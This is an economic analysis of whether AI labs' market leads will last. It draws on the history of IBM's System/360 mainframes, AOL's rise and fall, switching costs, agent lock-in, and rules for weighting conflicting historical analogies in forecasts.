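In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of six computers that would replace all its existing lines. The most powerful was about fifty times as fast as the least powerful, and a program written for one would run on the others. IBM puts the cost at $5 billion over four years, or about $1.25 billion a year. The company's revenue was $2.5 billion in 1962 and $3.2 billion in 1964, according to The Irish Times' *Betting on the mainframe pays off for IBM*, so the average annual cost was about 50% of 1962 revenue and 39%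 of 1964 revenue. Customers ordered more than 1,000 of the computers in the first month.

System/360 made it much cheaper to move from one IBM computer to another, but no cheaper to leave IBM. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on April 7th* puts IBM's market share in the 1960s after the launch at 65%, while *History of Computer Communications* puts it at 70% to 80%. People in the industry called IBM Snow White and its competitors the seven dwarfs: Burroughs, Control Data, General Electric, Honeywell, NCR, RCA and Univac. By 1972 General Electric had sold its computer business to Honeywell, and RCA had sold its own to Univac's parent company, Sperry.

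Other companies avoided IBM's switching costs by making equipment that fitted IBM's computers. Manufacturers such as Memorex used IBM's clear, published specifications for connecting disk and tape drives to System/360. Competing tape drives cost 25% to 50% less than IBM's and worked as well, according to ebbemunk.dk's *IBM fighting the Plug-Compatible Manufacturers*. An internal IBM report in February 1970 forecast that these competitors would have 22% of the tape drive market by 1973. Customers could easily swap one tape drive for another, so IBM had to create a switching cost by contract. In 1971 it responded with discounts of 8% for customers who signed a one-year lease on such equipment and 16% for a two-year lease.

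Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of System/360, left IBM and founded a company that sold mainframes able to run IBM's programs. Customers could switch to Amdahl without rewriting their software, yet in 1987 IBM still had about 85% of the market for mainframes that ran its software, according to Tech Insider's *Big Blues*. The need to rewrite software was evidently not the only thing that kept customers with IBM.

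The Department of Justice sued IBM for monopolization in January 1969. The trial began in 1975 and was still under way in January 1982, when the department dropped the case as without merit. Langlois's *Memes and Myths of Antitrust* treats the pursuit of IBM as part of a long American policy of undermining the country's leading companies. IBM spent 13 years under threat of a breakup and may have competed less fiercely as a result, so its market shares in those years may understate what switching costs alone could have protected.

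### How much an old computer helped IBM sell a new one

Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, measured how much a previous sale helped a manufacturer win the next one. He reconstructed the mainframe purchases of US federal agency offices between 1972 and 1983. In the simplest comparison, among offices that had computers from only one manufacturer, those with Honeywell computers bought from the same manufacturer again 84% of the time, those with Univac 73%, and those with IBM only 56%. In surveys of private companies, however, about 90% of IBM's customers stayed with it, more than any other manufacturer's.

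One possible explanation was politics. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman on the committee that oversaw computer purchases, had a reputation for delaying orders from IBM. Another was that many agencies had bought IBM's 1400 series in the early 1960s, and programs for those machines didn't run properly on System/360. IBM sold software that let a new computer imitate an old one, but government auditors advised agencies to redesign their programs instead because imitation wasted the new hardware.

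To separate these explanations, Greenstein used a statistical model to estimate which of the five largest manufacturers an office would choose. His main sample had 559 purchases. The model accounted for the computers already on site and their age, the size of the new computer, the kind of work it would do and the agency buying it.

Greenstein's estimates imply that a three-year-old system from any of the four manufacturers other than IBM multiplied that manufacturer's odds against a given competitor by about 10. A System/360, or its successor, System/370, multiplied IBM's odds by about 9, but an IBM system from an older family gave IBM no advantage. Most of IBM's apparent handicap in federal procurement therefore came from its own incompatible products, though Greenstein thinks politics probably played some part.

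Whether an office owned a system mattered much more than how many it owned or how much it had spent on them. This fits one-time switching costs, such as learning a new operating system. But customers may also buy again because they were satisfied, and Greenstein says his data can't fully separate satisfaction from switching costs. The contrast between IBM's two product families is the best evidence for switching costs, because IBM made both.

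Agencies complained that federal rules ignored the cost of converting their programs. *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* (Cabral and Greenstein, 1989) examined whether the government should count that cost and found the arguments for doing so unconvincing. In the earlier example, if the government adds $30,000 to every rival bid, the current supplier can win at almost $130,000. If the government ignores the $30,000, the current supplier has to bid close to $100,000. The government will then sometimes switch when it shouldn't, but it pays less when it stays. A company that buys a lot of AI could put the same pressure on its supplier.

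### Indirect entry

Competitors never won over most of IBM's mainframe customers. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, attribute IBM's decline to indirect entry, in which a new technology grows in a separate market before entering the established one. They argue that competition was more between types of computer, each with its own software and skilled users, than between companies.

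Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes, largely to laboratories and engineers. Most of these buyers had no mainframe programs to rewrite, so switching costs didn't protect IBM from DEC. The same was true of the individuals and small offices that bought personal computers. Both kinds of machine improved quickly, and software and expertise built up around them.

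By the late 1980s, smaller computers were good enough for some mainframe work. A consultant helping NBC prepare for the 1988 Olympics told a reporter that software for looking up athletes cost about $30,000 on a minicomputer and more than $80,000 on a mainframe. In October 1989, analysts blamed slow mainframe sales on customers moving to mid-size and desktop machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Computer Makers Unveil Mainframes*.

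Then the minicomputer makers DEC, Tandem and Hewlett-Packard all introduced mainframes in late 1989 and early 1990. Datapro's *Mainframes* (1990) explains that DEC's existing customers were outgrowing their machines, and DEC wanted to sell them something larger before IBM did.

Companies with large mainframes moved more slowly to client/server systems, which divide the work between a central computer and many PCs. Bresnahan and Greenstein's *The Competitive Crash in Large-Scale Commercial Computing* compared individual buyers in the mid-1980s with buyers in the early 1990s, when these systems were new. Many buyers waited for the technology to mature. IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993.

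The case record dates the market from 1951, when the US Census Bureau received the first UNIVAC:

| Age | Date | Leader's share | Firms above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1956 | No comparable figure | Not known |
| 10 years | 1961 | IBM, about two-thirds | Not known |
| Under 20 years | Late 1960s | IBM, 65% to 80% | 1 or 2 |
| 39 years | 1990 | IBM, 64% | 2 |

Unisys, formed when Burroughs and Sperry merged, was the only firm besides IBM above 10% in 1990, with 22%. The HHI was at least 4,400 in 1961 and at least 4,600 in 1990. The two figures may be based on different ways of counting computers, but IBM's share seems to have barely changed in 29 years. IBM kept its lead in mainframes while mainframes became a smaller part of computing, as desktops did after phones arrived.

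### Changing models

Switching costs for raw model access are low. Narayanan and Kapur call them minimal, partly because routing software can translate an application's requests into each lab's format. A developer who uses it can change models by changing a setting.

Many customers don't need to leave one lab to use another. Businesses on Ramp that pay both OpenAI and Anthropic can move spending between them without opening or closing an account. Marshall reports that in September 2026, spending on OpenAI's Astra model overtook spending on Anthropic's Fable in Ramp's data. But Anthropic had more paying businesses than OpenAI in both August and October. Counting only the customers who left would miss most of this shift in spending.

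However, only 11% of the teams building on models in Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey had switched vendors completely in the previous year. Another 66% had moved to a newer model from the same vendor, and 23% had changed nothing. That is far more switching than in cloud computing, but it does not suggest that customers routinely change vendors.

These results are consistent with the large swings in market share because business spending on AI grew so fast that more than four-fifths of it in September 2026 was new within the past year. If growth slowed to 20% a year, only a sixth of each year's spending would be new, and equally large swings would require many customers to move their existing work. Even small switching costs could then slow changes in market share. A forecaster who assumes that swings as large as those of 2023 to 2026 will continue until 2031 will probably overestimate how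 much shares can move in the later years.

New models also give customers a regular reason to reconsider their supplier. Instructions that worked well with one version may work less well with the next, even from the same lab, so a careful company retests its application and can run the same tests on a competitor's model. IBM's federal customers were in a similar position when their 1400s wore out, and IBM lost its advantage with them. A lab whose new models behaved just like its old ones would have the stronger position IBM had with System/360.

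### Agents as digital workers

Narayanan and Kapur expect labs to respond to low switching costs by selling products that are harder to replace. They say enterprise software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades partly because it is hard for customers to leave. A lab can make leaving harder by combining an interchangeable model with things specific to one customer. The table compares the switching costs of a model and an agent, using many of Narayanan and Kapur's examples.

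| Source of the cost | Model used through an API | Agent built into a company's work |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Instructions and tests | Workflows, custom skills, connections to other systems |
| Staff | Few employees notice | Employees know this agent and may have lost practice at the work |
| Data | Little stays with the lab | Memory, past conversations, indexed documents |
| Contract | Discounts for committed spending | The same, sometimes bundled with office software |
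| Risk | Worse answers on some tasks | A whole process stops |

Narayanan and Kapur's most extreme case is the digital worker, an agent that a company treats as a member of staff. They suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first such product from a major lab. An agent that works with every team learns things that nobody has written down, such as who really approves an expense. If the company can't take that knowledge to another supplier, they write, the agent becomes "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired."

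They also give reasons to doubt that this will work. Large companies will probably demand the right to move before they sign. Much of the data that could tie them to an agent sits in established systems such as Salesforce and SAP, which the labs don't control. Open standards could make it easy to replace the layer that coordinates agents. Microsoft and Google can add an agent to office software that a company already pays for, so OpenAI and Anthropic might lose the customer even if they build the better product. Narayanan and Kapur call digital workers the most speculative of the labs' strategies and the one they expect companies to resist most.

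VentureBeat's August 2026 survey gives some early evidence on how deeply companies build on one lab's agent platform. Of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's platform, 52 (69%) called it their main one, compared with 17 of 45 (38%) for Anthropic's. The samples are small, so the true shares could plausibly be 59% to 80% for OpenAI and 24% to 52% for Anthropic. The gap is probably not due to chance alone, but the respondents volunteered, and companies that used both platforms count in both groups.

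The same survey suggests that few of these choices are final. The 168 companies reported 216 uses of the four largest vendors' platforms, so many used more than one. 121 companies named platforms they were considering adopting, adding or replacing within a year. A third expected a mix of a lab's own tools and outside ones to control their agents at the end of 2026, while about a quarter expected a lab or other model provider to control them. The leading platform also changed from Microsoft to Anthropic, back to Microsoft and then to OpenAI between spring and August. VentureBeat attributes these changes to surveying different respondents each time, so the survey can't show whether any company was locked in.

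If agents lock companies in, concentration in 2031 would depend heavily on market shares at the time of lock-in, because switching costs preserve a lead no matter how the leader got it. IBM's history suggests that challengers would then grow among customers with no agent to replace. Open-weight models could be the equivalent of minicomputers, since they already do a lot of work for very little money. Their developers, like the minicomputer makers, might barely appear in the established market's figures until they were strong enough to enter that market.

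### Rewriting software with AI

AI is also making it cheaper to leave a supplier. The largest cost of leaving IBM was rewriting programs, and in 2026 engineers used AI agents to rewrite very large ones. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. With one engineer supervising, Claude rewrote about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days.

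*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team supporting him, and put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. He estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a team a year or two.

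Both examples come from companies that sell AI coding tools, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and GitHub sells Copilot. Both are also close to ideal cases, because the engineers knew the old program well and could check whether the new one did the same thing. A bank with forty-year-old software that nobody fully understands would have a harder time, and a wrong balance would do more harm than a bug in a programming tool.

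Still, cheaper rewriting should weaken lock-in to agents as well as to older software. An agent's workflows and connections are mostly text and code, which a competitor's model can read and adapt. In the earlier example, if AI cut the switching cost from $30,000 to $5,000, the most a supplier could charge an old customer would fall from $130,000 to $105,000. The labs also have good reason to do the switching work for customers who want to leave a competitor, just as manufacturers in the example sold the first computer below cost.

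If an agent's memory stays on the lab's servers in a form that the customer can't export, AI can't rewrite it for a competitor's model, and the new agent has to learn about the company from the beginning. Narayanan and Kapur therefore want rules on portability and common standards early, before companies have much to lose by moving.

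## Whether an early lead lasts: AOL

People who think OpenAI's lead won't last often point to AOL, originally America Online. AOL led American internet access for about a decade, compared with about three decades for IBM in mainframes, even though leaving AOL could mean giving up an e-mail address.

### How AOL got its lead

AOL sold a program that dialed a local number over an ordinary phone line and opened simple menus for e-mail, chat rooms, news and shopping. Older services such as CompuServe and Prodigy did much the same, but AOL was very easy to try. According to America Online's annual report, *Form 10-K* (1996), IBM, Apple, Compaq and other PC makers preinstalled the program, and bookstores and software shops offered free trials. Five hours a month cost $9.95, and each further hour cost $2.95. In one year AOL increased its modems for answering customers' calls from 20,000 to 140,000.

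The web could have ended AOL's growth, because anyone with an internet connection could reach it without AOL. The Pew Research Center (1996) found that some of the major online services were losing subscribers as people signed up with internet providers. AOL, which had built web access into its service, kept growing.

The table shows AOL's subscriber numbers over 20 years. Figures up to 2000 come from the Los Angeles Times (1995), the 1996 annual report, the New York University case study *America Online Inc* (1999) and an America Online press release (2000). Later figures come from Internet News' *Ted Leaves, But AOL's Woes Remain*, ClickZ's *Time Warner Revenues Up, Despite AOL*, World Screen's *Time Warner Delivers Q4, Full-Year Gains*, The Register (2008), Digital Trends and Fortune (2014).

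| Date | AOL subscribers |
|---|---|
| July 1994 | 0.9 million |
| July 1995 | 3 million |
| June 1996 | 6.2 million |
| Mid-1999 | over 17 million |
| March 2000 | 22.2 million |
| End of 2002 | 26.5 million |
| End of 2005 | 19.5 million |
| End of 2006 | 13.2 million |
| End of 2007 | 9.3 million |
| Third quarter of 2009 | 5.4 million |
| 2014 | 2.3 million |

The counts up to 2000 may include members abroad, while those from 2002 on cover only the United States. AOL also sold accounts in bulk to retailers. Internet News' *AOL Might Have Puffed Up Sub Figures* puts these at about 830,000 in 2001 and 2002, or 15% of the growth in subscribers.

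AOL's market share is hard to calculate for most years, but ClickZ's *5 Million US Consumers Go Online in Q1* (2000) gives 50.3 million American online subscribers in early 2000. AOL's 22.2 million members would be 44% of that total. Including members abroad raises this estimate, while leaving out CompuServe, which AOL had bought, lowers it.

### Broadband and the Time Warner merger

AOL didn't own the phone lines its customers used, and at first it didn't need to. American phone companies were common carriers, which have to serve everyone on equal terms, so any internet provider could reach any home with a phone. Cable companies had no such duty, and they sold high-speed access through internet providers that they largely owned. AOL couldn't get acceptable terms from the cable companies, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2001).

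In early 2000, cable modems and DSL, a fast connection over phone lines, still had only 5% of subscribers between them. But in a single quarter, cable subscriptions grew by 44% and DSL by 183%, compared with 10% for dial-up.

AOL saw the danger and campaigned for rules that would open cable networks to competitors. It also made deals with DSL providers. To develop satellite internet, it invested $1.5 billion in 1999 in General Motors, whose subsidiary Hughes owned the satellite company DirecTV. In January 2000 it announced a merger with Time Warner, which owned CNN, Warner Bros. and the country's second-largest cable business. It was the largest merger announced up to then.

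Merging with Time Warner gave AOL little control over broadband. Time Warner served 12.7 million of the country's 67 million cable customers, or 19%. The Federal Trade Commission, which reviews mergers for harm to competition, also made the merged company open its cables to other internet providers. Outside Time Warner's territory, AOL still needed permission from companies that wanted to sell internet access themselves.

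AOL then tried to sell its service without the internet connection. In December 2002, it began asking other companies' broadband customers to pay an extra $15 a month for its content and communication tools (Howe 2002). It had also raised prices for existing subscribers, and its subscription revenue grew 16% that year. But its American subscribers had peaked at 26.7 million, and it lost 2.8 million of them in 2005, despite deals to sell its service together with broadband from BellSouth, Verizon and Time Warner Cable.

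In August 2006 AOL made most of its services free and turned to advertising. It lost 6.3 million subscribers that year, almost a third of the total. AOL's *Form 10-K* for 2009 attributes the long decline to broadband, but also to AOL's own marketing cuts and the free availability of its content. The steep fall after 2006 was therefore partly the result of AOL's own decisions. By May 2007 it had 12 million subscribers and had dropped to third place among internet providers, behind Comcast with 12.9 million and AT&T with 12.1 million, according to BetaNews' *AOL Falls to Third Largest ISP* (2007). Time Warner made AOL a separate company again in December 2009.

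### What AOL had and what it lacked

AOL had a famous brand and members with a strong habit of using it. Internet News' *AOL Worldwide Membership Hits 34 Million* (2002) says members spent more than an hour a day on the service. One analyst estimated in 2000 that they spent about 85% of their time online inside AOL's own pages. They also had AOL e-mail addresses and lists of friends they could reach through AOL's instant messaging.

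All this slowed the decline but did not stop it. In 2009 the remaining subscribers had been paying for eight years on average, and about 3.4% left each month, after counting those who joined or came back. At that rate AOL would lose about a third of its subscribers in a year. Fortune reported that some people still paying in 2014 had forgotten to cancel, and others wrongly thought they would lose their e-mail account if they did. By then 70% of Americans had broadband at home and 2% used dial-up.

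AOL did not control broadband, the next means of access. Its other advantages didn't depend on the phone line, so customers could keep most of them when they switched to a faster connection. Once e-mail was free, a person could keep an AOL address and pay Comcast for the connection. IBM had lost ground in a similar way, to smaller computers that developed outside its market, but its mainframe customers still needed mainframes.

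AOL's fall didn't make internet access an open market. Dial-up customers could choose among many providers, but homes that wanted broadband usually had to buy it from a company with a cable or phone line to the house. A forecast that a leader will fall is therefore different from a forecast that the market will become less concentrated.

The case record dates the market from 1995, when the web began to reach ordinary households:

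| Age | Date | Leader's share | Firms above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Early 2000 | AOL, about 44% | 1 |
| 10 years | End of 2005 | AOL, no comparable figure | Not known |
| 12 years | 2007 | Comcast, no comparable figure | Not known |
| 19 years | 2014 | Comcast, no comparable figure | Not known |

The count for 2000 is one because AOL had about five times as many dial-up subscribers as its nearest competitor, whose share was therefore about 9%. AOL lost its lead because customers switched to broadband connections, which other companies owned.

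### A wrong forecast about instant messaging

The Time Warner merger also led to a careful forecast that proved wrong. AOL ran the most popular instant messaging services, which let people see which friends were online and exchange short texts instantly. When the FCC approved the merger in January 2001, it feared that AOL would come to dominate messaging, including video services that would need fast connections.

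It reasoned that messaging, like the telephone, has a direct network effect. If the services are about the same size, each gains by connecting to the others, because a service that refuses cuts its users off from most people. A service much larger than the rest does better by refusing. Suppose 80 people use AOL and 20 use a competitor. If the two don't connect, each AOL user loses touch with 20 people, while each of the competitor's users loses touch with 80. The competitor's users therefore have a reason to move to AOL, and the gap widens as they do.

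The facts seemed to fit. AOL had more users than all its competitors combined, and in 1999 it had repeatedly blocked their attempts to connect to its network. The FCC considered several reasons why the market might not tip and rejected each of them:

- People could use several messaging programs at once. The FCC thought this too inconvenient, since it meant separate accounts, passwords and lists of friends.
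- Groups of friends could move together. The FCC replied that no two people's lists match exactly, so someone always gets left behind.
- Microsoft, which was building its messenger into Windows, could catch up. The FCC thought AOL's head start too large, and said that even success would only produce two dominant firms.
- A new technology could replace AOL's. The FCC saw no sign of one.

The FCC therefore barred AOL from offering video messaging over Time Warner's network until AOL connected its system to competitors' systems or showed that the rule was no longer needed.

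The FCC lifted the condition two and a half years later. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) puts AOL's share of messaging users at 75.3% in March 2000, 61.5% in December 2000 and 58.5% in February 2003. Microsoft and Yahoo had about 20% each and were growing. The leader in a tipping market should gain share as the market grows, but AOL was losing it. Michael Powell, who had opposed the condition in 2001 and now chaired the FCC, wrote that events had confirmed his analysis (*Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell*, 2003).

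The theory was sound, but it assumed that people would choose one service. Messaging programs were free, so a Yahoo user could install AOL's program too, reach people on both, and have no reason to leave Yahoo. In 2001 the FCC knew that millions of people used more than one service. It took this as proof of how much they wanted to reach everyone, which was probably true, but overlooked that it also let the smaller services survive. By 2003 the FCC was treating the same behavior as evidence against the market tipping to one service.

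The FCC also gave too much weight to the total number of users. Outside observers estimated that AOL had more than 150 million registered accounts, but most people care about whether their own friends are there. A group that already talked on Yahoo gained little from the millions of strangers on AOL.

The forecast wasn't as wrong as the chairman made it sound. Most of AOL's loss of share came before the FCC issued its order, and AOL lost only three points in the two years after it. Two of the five commissioners voted against lifting the condition, and in their dissent they called the loss slight (FCC, 2003). BellSouth, a phone company, added that 20% of AOL's messaging users also had another service, so the shares understated AOL's reach. If each of those people used one other service, AOL still reached about two-thirds of everyone who used any of the three.

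The HHI for messaging in early 2003 was about 4,290, slightly higher than the current figure for enterprise spending on model APIs. A market can be highly concentrated without tipping. The condition probably made little difference to text messaging, since it restricted only video.

To avoid the same mistake with AI, a forecaster who expects network effects to produce one winner should first check whether customers use several suppliers at once. Half of the businesses on Ramp that pay for AI already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic.

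### How long early leaders usually last

AOL is one early leader, and economists and marketing researchers have studied many others. In 1993 Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis published a study of about 500 brands in 50 product categories, many of them household goods. Earlier studies had found that pioneers, the first firms to sell a product, ended up with about 30% of the market. But those studies mostly surveyed companies that still existed, which introduced survivorship bias. Golder and Tellis used old newspapers, magazines and books to find out which firms had actually been first.

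They also looked at early leaders, the firms with the largest share while a category was starting to grow quickly. These firms had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

AOL was an early leader but not the first entrant, since CompuServe and Prodigy came before it. About half of early leaders eventually lose first place, so it was ordinary for AOL to lose its lead. Losing nearly all its customers was much less common.

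It is harder to say which AI company these rates apply to. ChatGPT is the early leader among consumers. OpenAI also pioneered commercial model APIs and led that market in 2023, but Anthropic leads it now. If fast growth continues for years, the early leader may still be undecided.

A company with a large lead can stay ahead for a long time by luck alone. To work out what should count as a long time, John Sutton's 2007 paper *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* examined 45 Japanese industries over 23 years and compared how long leaders lasted with how long they would have lasted if market shares had drifted at random.

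Suppose a leader is 10 points ahead of its closest competitor, and the gap changes at random by about 2 points a year. Random changes partly cancel out, so over 25 years they add up to about 2 × √25, or 10 points. The competitor has a 16% chance of being ahead at the end, even though the leader has no special advantage. If the gap changes by about 4 points a year, the chance is 31%.

Market shares in AI have moved much faster. Between the end of 2023 and the middle of 2025, the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares of API spending changed by 45 percentage points. The industries Sutton studied were mostly mature, so they are a better guide to AI after its growth slows than to the next few years.

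Adding AOL to the 50 categories as one more early leader that lost its place lowers the share of survivors only from 53% to 52%. People remember AOL because it fell so far, and they bring it up when they already suspect that OpenAI will fall. Someone with the opposite hunch could pick Amazon Web Services, which led cloud computing early on and still does. AOL is more useful for showing forecasters how a lead can end, so they know what to look for.

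### The comparison with OpenAI

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five similarities between AOL and OpenAI. Ordinary people equated AOL with the internet, as they now equate ChatGPT with AI. Investors valued AOL at more than $220 billion in 2000, or over $420 billion in today's money, and OpenAI at more than $500 billion. Both companies wanted to offer a wide range of applications, combined subscriptions with advertising, and used low prices to reach a mass market, in OpenAI's case with an $8 monthly plan.

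The similarities between AOL and OpenAI are mostly real, though Parekh describes AOL as a pioneer of flat pricing when it was still charging by the hour in 1996. But none of these similarities caused AOL's decline. If AOL had had a lower valuation or no advertising, its customers would still have wanted faster connections. Parekh claims only that OpenAI faces much stronger competitors than AOL did, not that it will fail.

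Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI is AOL*, predicts failure for two reasons. The first is financial. Shapiro says that both companies hid their losses by investing in partners who then bought from them, and that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. This is a poor description of AOL, which reported a profit of $1.2 billion on revenue of $6.9 billion in the year to June 2000. Investigators later examined whether AOL had inflated its advertising revenue, but subscriptions brought in almost two-thirds of total revenue, and in 2009 they still produced most of its operating income. AOL ran into trouble because it lost subscribers. OpenAI's losses may well be dangerous, but AOL's history isn't evidence for that.

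Shapiro's other reason is that both companies sold a simple feature that larger companies would absorb and give away. This happened to AOL's e-mail, news and chat, but people kept buying internet access from other companies. The comparison therefore depends on whether ChatGPT is more like AOL's e-mail, news and chat or its internet access.

### How attached ChatGPT's users are

ChatGPT has far more users than AOL ever had, but they use it less. It had between 800 and 900 million weekly users early in 2026 and 1.2 billion by September. Its 100 million paying customers are about three times AOL's 35 million subscribers worldwide at the end of 2002. But they are a small minority of ChatGPT's users, whereas nearly all of AOL's subscribers paid.

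Evans points out that 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day. AOL's members spent an hour a day on its service in the year membership peaked. That habit didn't keep customers from leaving, so ChatGPT's weaker one probably won't either. However, the message figure is a year old, and paying users probably use ChatGPT much more.

ChatGPT's share of chatbot users fell below half in 2026, although it still has most of the sessions. So far it is still adding users, and has lost share only because its competitors are growing faster. This growth is weak evidence that its lead will last, because AOL also kept adding subscribers for at least two years after broadband began to spread quickly.

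### What could play the part of broadband

The usual objection to comparing OpenAI with AOL is that OpenAI builds frontier models itself, while AOL didn't own the technology that replaced it. Whether this objection holds depends on what replaces the chatbot.

Assistants built into devices are the closest match to broadband, because Google and Apple control the phones, as the cable companies controlled the cables. Building good models doesn't help OpenAI much if people talk to whatever assistant comes with their phone. But unlike cable customers, who couldn't install a different cable, iPhone owners can install ChatGPT in a minute. OpenAI is also working on its own device with Jony Ive, the former Apple designer.

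If people hand whole tasks to an agent that works inside their other software, they may stop opening a chatbot. OpenAI can answer this threat better than the others, because agents run on the models it makes, and its Codex is already one of the two leading coding agents. AOL would have been in this position if it had owned a large cable network. The remaining threat is that a competitor builds better agents, which is ordinary competition.

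A model good enough for everyday work that ran on a laptop or phone would need no subscription and no API. Evans mentions that AI could end up as a huge number of models of many sizes, some running for free on people's devices. Free local models would hurt every company that sells access to models, including Anthropic, and could shrink the market in the forecast instead of changing its leader. OpenAI could release such a model but would earn little from it.

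In 2000, broadband had 5% of subscribers and was growing several times as fast as dial-up, which was an early warning for AOL. Open-weight models, which customers can already run on their own machines, have a similar share of enterprise spending on models. That share is falling while their share of tokens grows, so a forecaster who watches only spending could miss when they begin to replace paid models.

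## How to weight analogies that disagree

About ten years after each market began, the leader's share was over 90% in desktop operating systems, two-thirds in mainframes, over 40% in cloud infrastructure and 36% in web search. Each of these industries resembles AI in some way, so a forecaster who uses all of them needs a rule for combining their market shares into one forecast.

### Five rules

Suppose a forecaster has only two cases, cloud computing and desktop operating systems. The leader's share is 40% in cloud computing and 90% in operating systems. The forecaster rates each case's similarity to AI from 0 to 10, giving cloud computing an 8 and operating systems a 2.

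The simplest rule is to use only the closest case, which gives a forecast of 40%. Operating systems then have no influence, and neither would a third industry rated 7.

Another rule is to give every case equal weight, which gives an average of 65%. This needs no ratings, but the forecaster still has to decide which industries to include, and leaving one out gives it a weight of zero.

A compromise is to weight each case by its similarity:

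w_i = s_i / Σ s_j

Here s_i is the rating of case i, and the denominator is the sum of all the ratings. Cloud computing gets a weight of 0.8 and operating systems 0.2, so the forecast is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50%. *Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) recommends this method to executives who can't say what causes success in the business they are entering.

In a 2006 paper called "Empirical Similarity", Itzhak Gilboa, Offer Lieberman and David Schmeidler proposed learning the ratings from data. A common formula for this is

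s = e^(−w × d²)

where d is the difference between a past case and AI on some feature, and w is how much that feature matters. Suppose cloud computing differs from AI by 1 point and operating systems by 2 points. If w is 0, both cases count equally and the forecast is 65%. If w is 0.5, the forecast is 49%, and if w is 2, cloud computing gets nearly all the weight and the forecast is 40%. The forecaster picks the w that would have best predicted past cases from one another.

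We can't estimate w, the weight on a feature, from two cases, because each case can be predicted only from the other, and that prediction is the same for any w. Six cases aren't much better, since each feature needs its own w.

The fifth rule, partial pooling, combines a narrow class of close matches with a broad class that has more cases:

forecast = λ × narrow average + (1 − λ) × broad average, with λ = n / (n + k)

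The narrow class's average gets a weight of λ = n/(n + k), and the broad class's average gets the rest. Here n is the number of cases in the narrow class, and k is the variance among cases within a class divided by the variance between class averages. If leaders' shares typically vary by 20 points within a class and class averages vary by 14, k is 400/196, or about 2. The broad class could be the 50 product categories that Golder and Tellis studied, in which early leaders had 28% of the market on average. If the narrow class has two cases that average 65%, λ is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 28 = 46.5%. With 20 cases, λ would be 0.91 and the broad class would get only 9% of the weight. Kahneman and Tversky's publisher, who moved only part of the way from average sales to a hunch, used the same logic.

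| Rule | Forecast of the leader's share |
|---|---|
| Closest case only | 40% |
| Equal average | 65% |
| Weighted by similarity | 50% |
| Learned similarity, with w = 0.5 | 49% |
| Partial pooling | 46.5% |

An average can also describe a market unlike either case. Nothing in the history of cloud computing or Windows suggests a leader with a 50% share. Treating the weights as probabilities is often better. The forecast is then an 80% chance of a market like cloud computing and a 20% chance of one like Windows. A regulator worried about monopoly needs to know about that 20% chance, which the average hides.

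A forecaster should also calculate the HHI for each case before averaging. If the leader has an 80% chance of a 40% share and a 20% chance of a 90% share, its average share is 50%, which would contribute 2,500 points to the HHI. But the two cases contribute 1,600 and 8,100 points, which average 2,900 when weighted by their probabilities.

### Experiments on conflicts, investments and films

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004; journal version 2007), Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts had ended, including a hostile takeover, a strike threat in professional sports and a dispute between two countries over a dam. Green and Armstrong disguised the details and offered three to six possible outcomes for each conflict.

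Some experts simply made a prediction. Others first listed similar conflicts they knew of, rated each from 0 to 10 for similarity, and noted which possible outcome it matched. Green and Armstrong then took the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as the forecast.

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | not applicable | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 106 | 32% |
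| Closest analogy, applied by rule | 97 | 46% |

The rule did better in seven of the eight conflicts, though its success ranged from 92% for the dam to 8% for the takeover. It also did better than the experts who supplied the analogies, whose own predictions were right 42% of the time. In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction contradicted the expert's own analogies, the prediction was right 25% of the time, and the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

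Experts who thought of at least two analogies got 56% of their forecasts right, compared with 38% for those who thought of one. The first group may have known more about the subject, although experts with five or more years in conflict management did no better than the rest. Green and Armstrong didn't assign the volunteers to the two methods at random, so part of the difference between the methods could come from who chose to do the extra work.

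Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of combining all the analogies, three of which used the similarity ratings. These were right 39% or 40% of the time, compared with 46% for the closest analogy. In a study of this size, chance could easily explain that gap.

Experiments on investments and films favor using more cases. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found that private-equity investors did better with a whole class of similar deals than with a few they remembered. In a similar exercise described in McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, investors planned out an ongoing investment step by step and expected a return of about 50%. They then filled in a table of comparable investments and saw that their figure was more than double the return on the most similar ones. Because the investment was still under way, the exercise can't show which figure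 was more accurate.

The film study checked its forecasts against real outcomes. According to Courtney and colleagues, ordinary moviegoers read a short summary of each of 19 new films and rated how similar it was to earlier ones. Each forecast was the average revenue of the earlier films, weighted by those ratings. These forecasts were twice as accurate as expert opinion and the standard statistical method, and were especially good at identifying films that would earn little.

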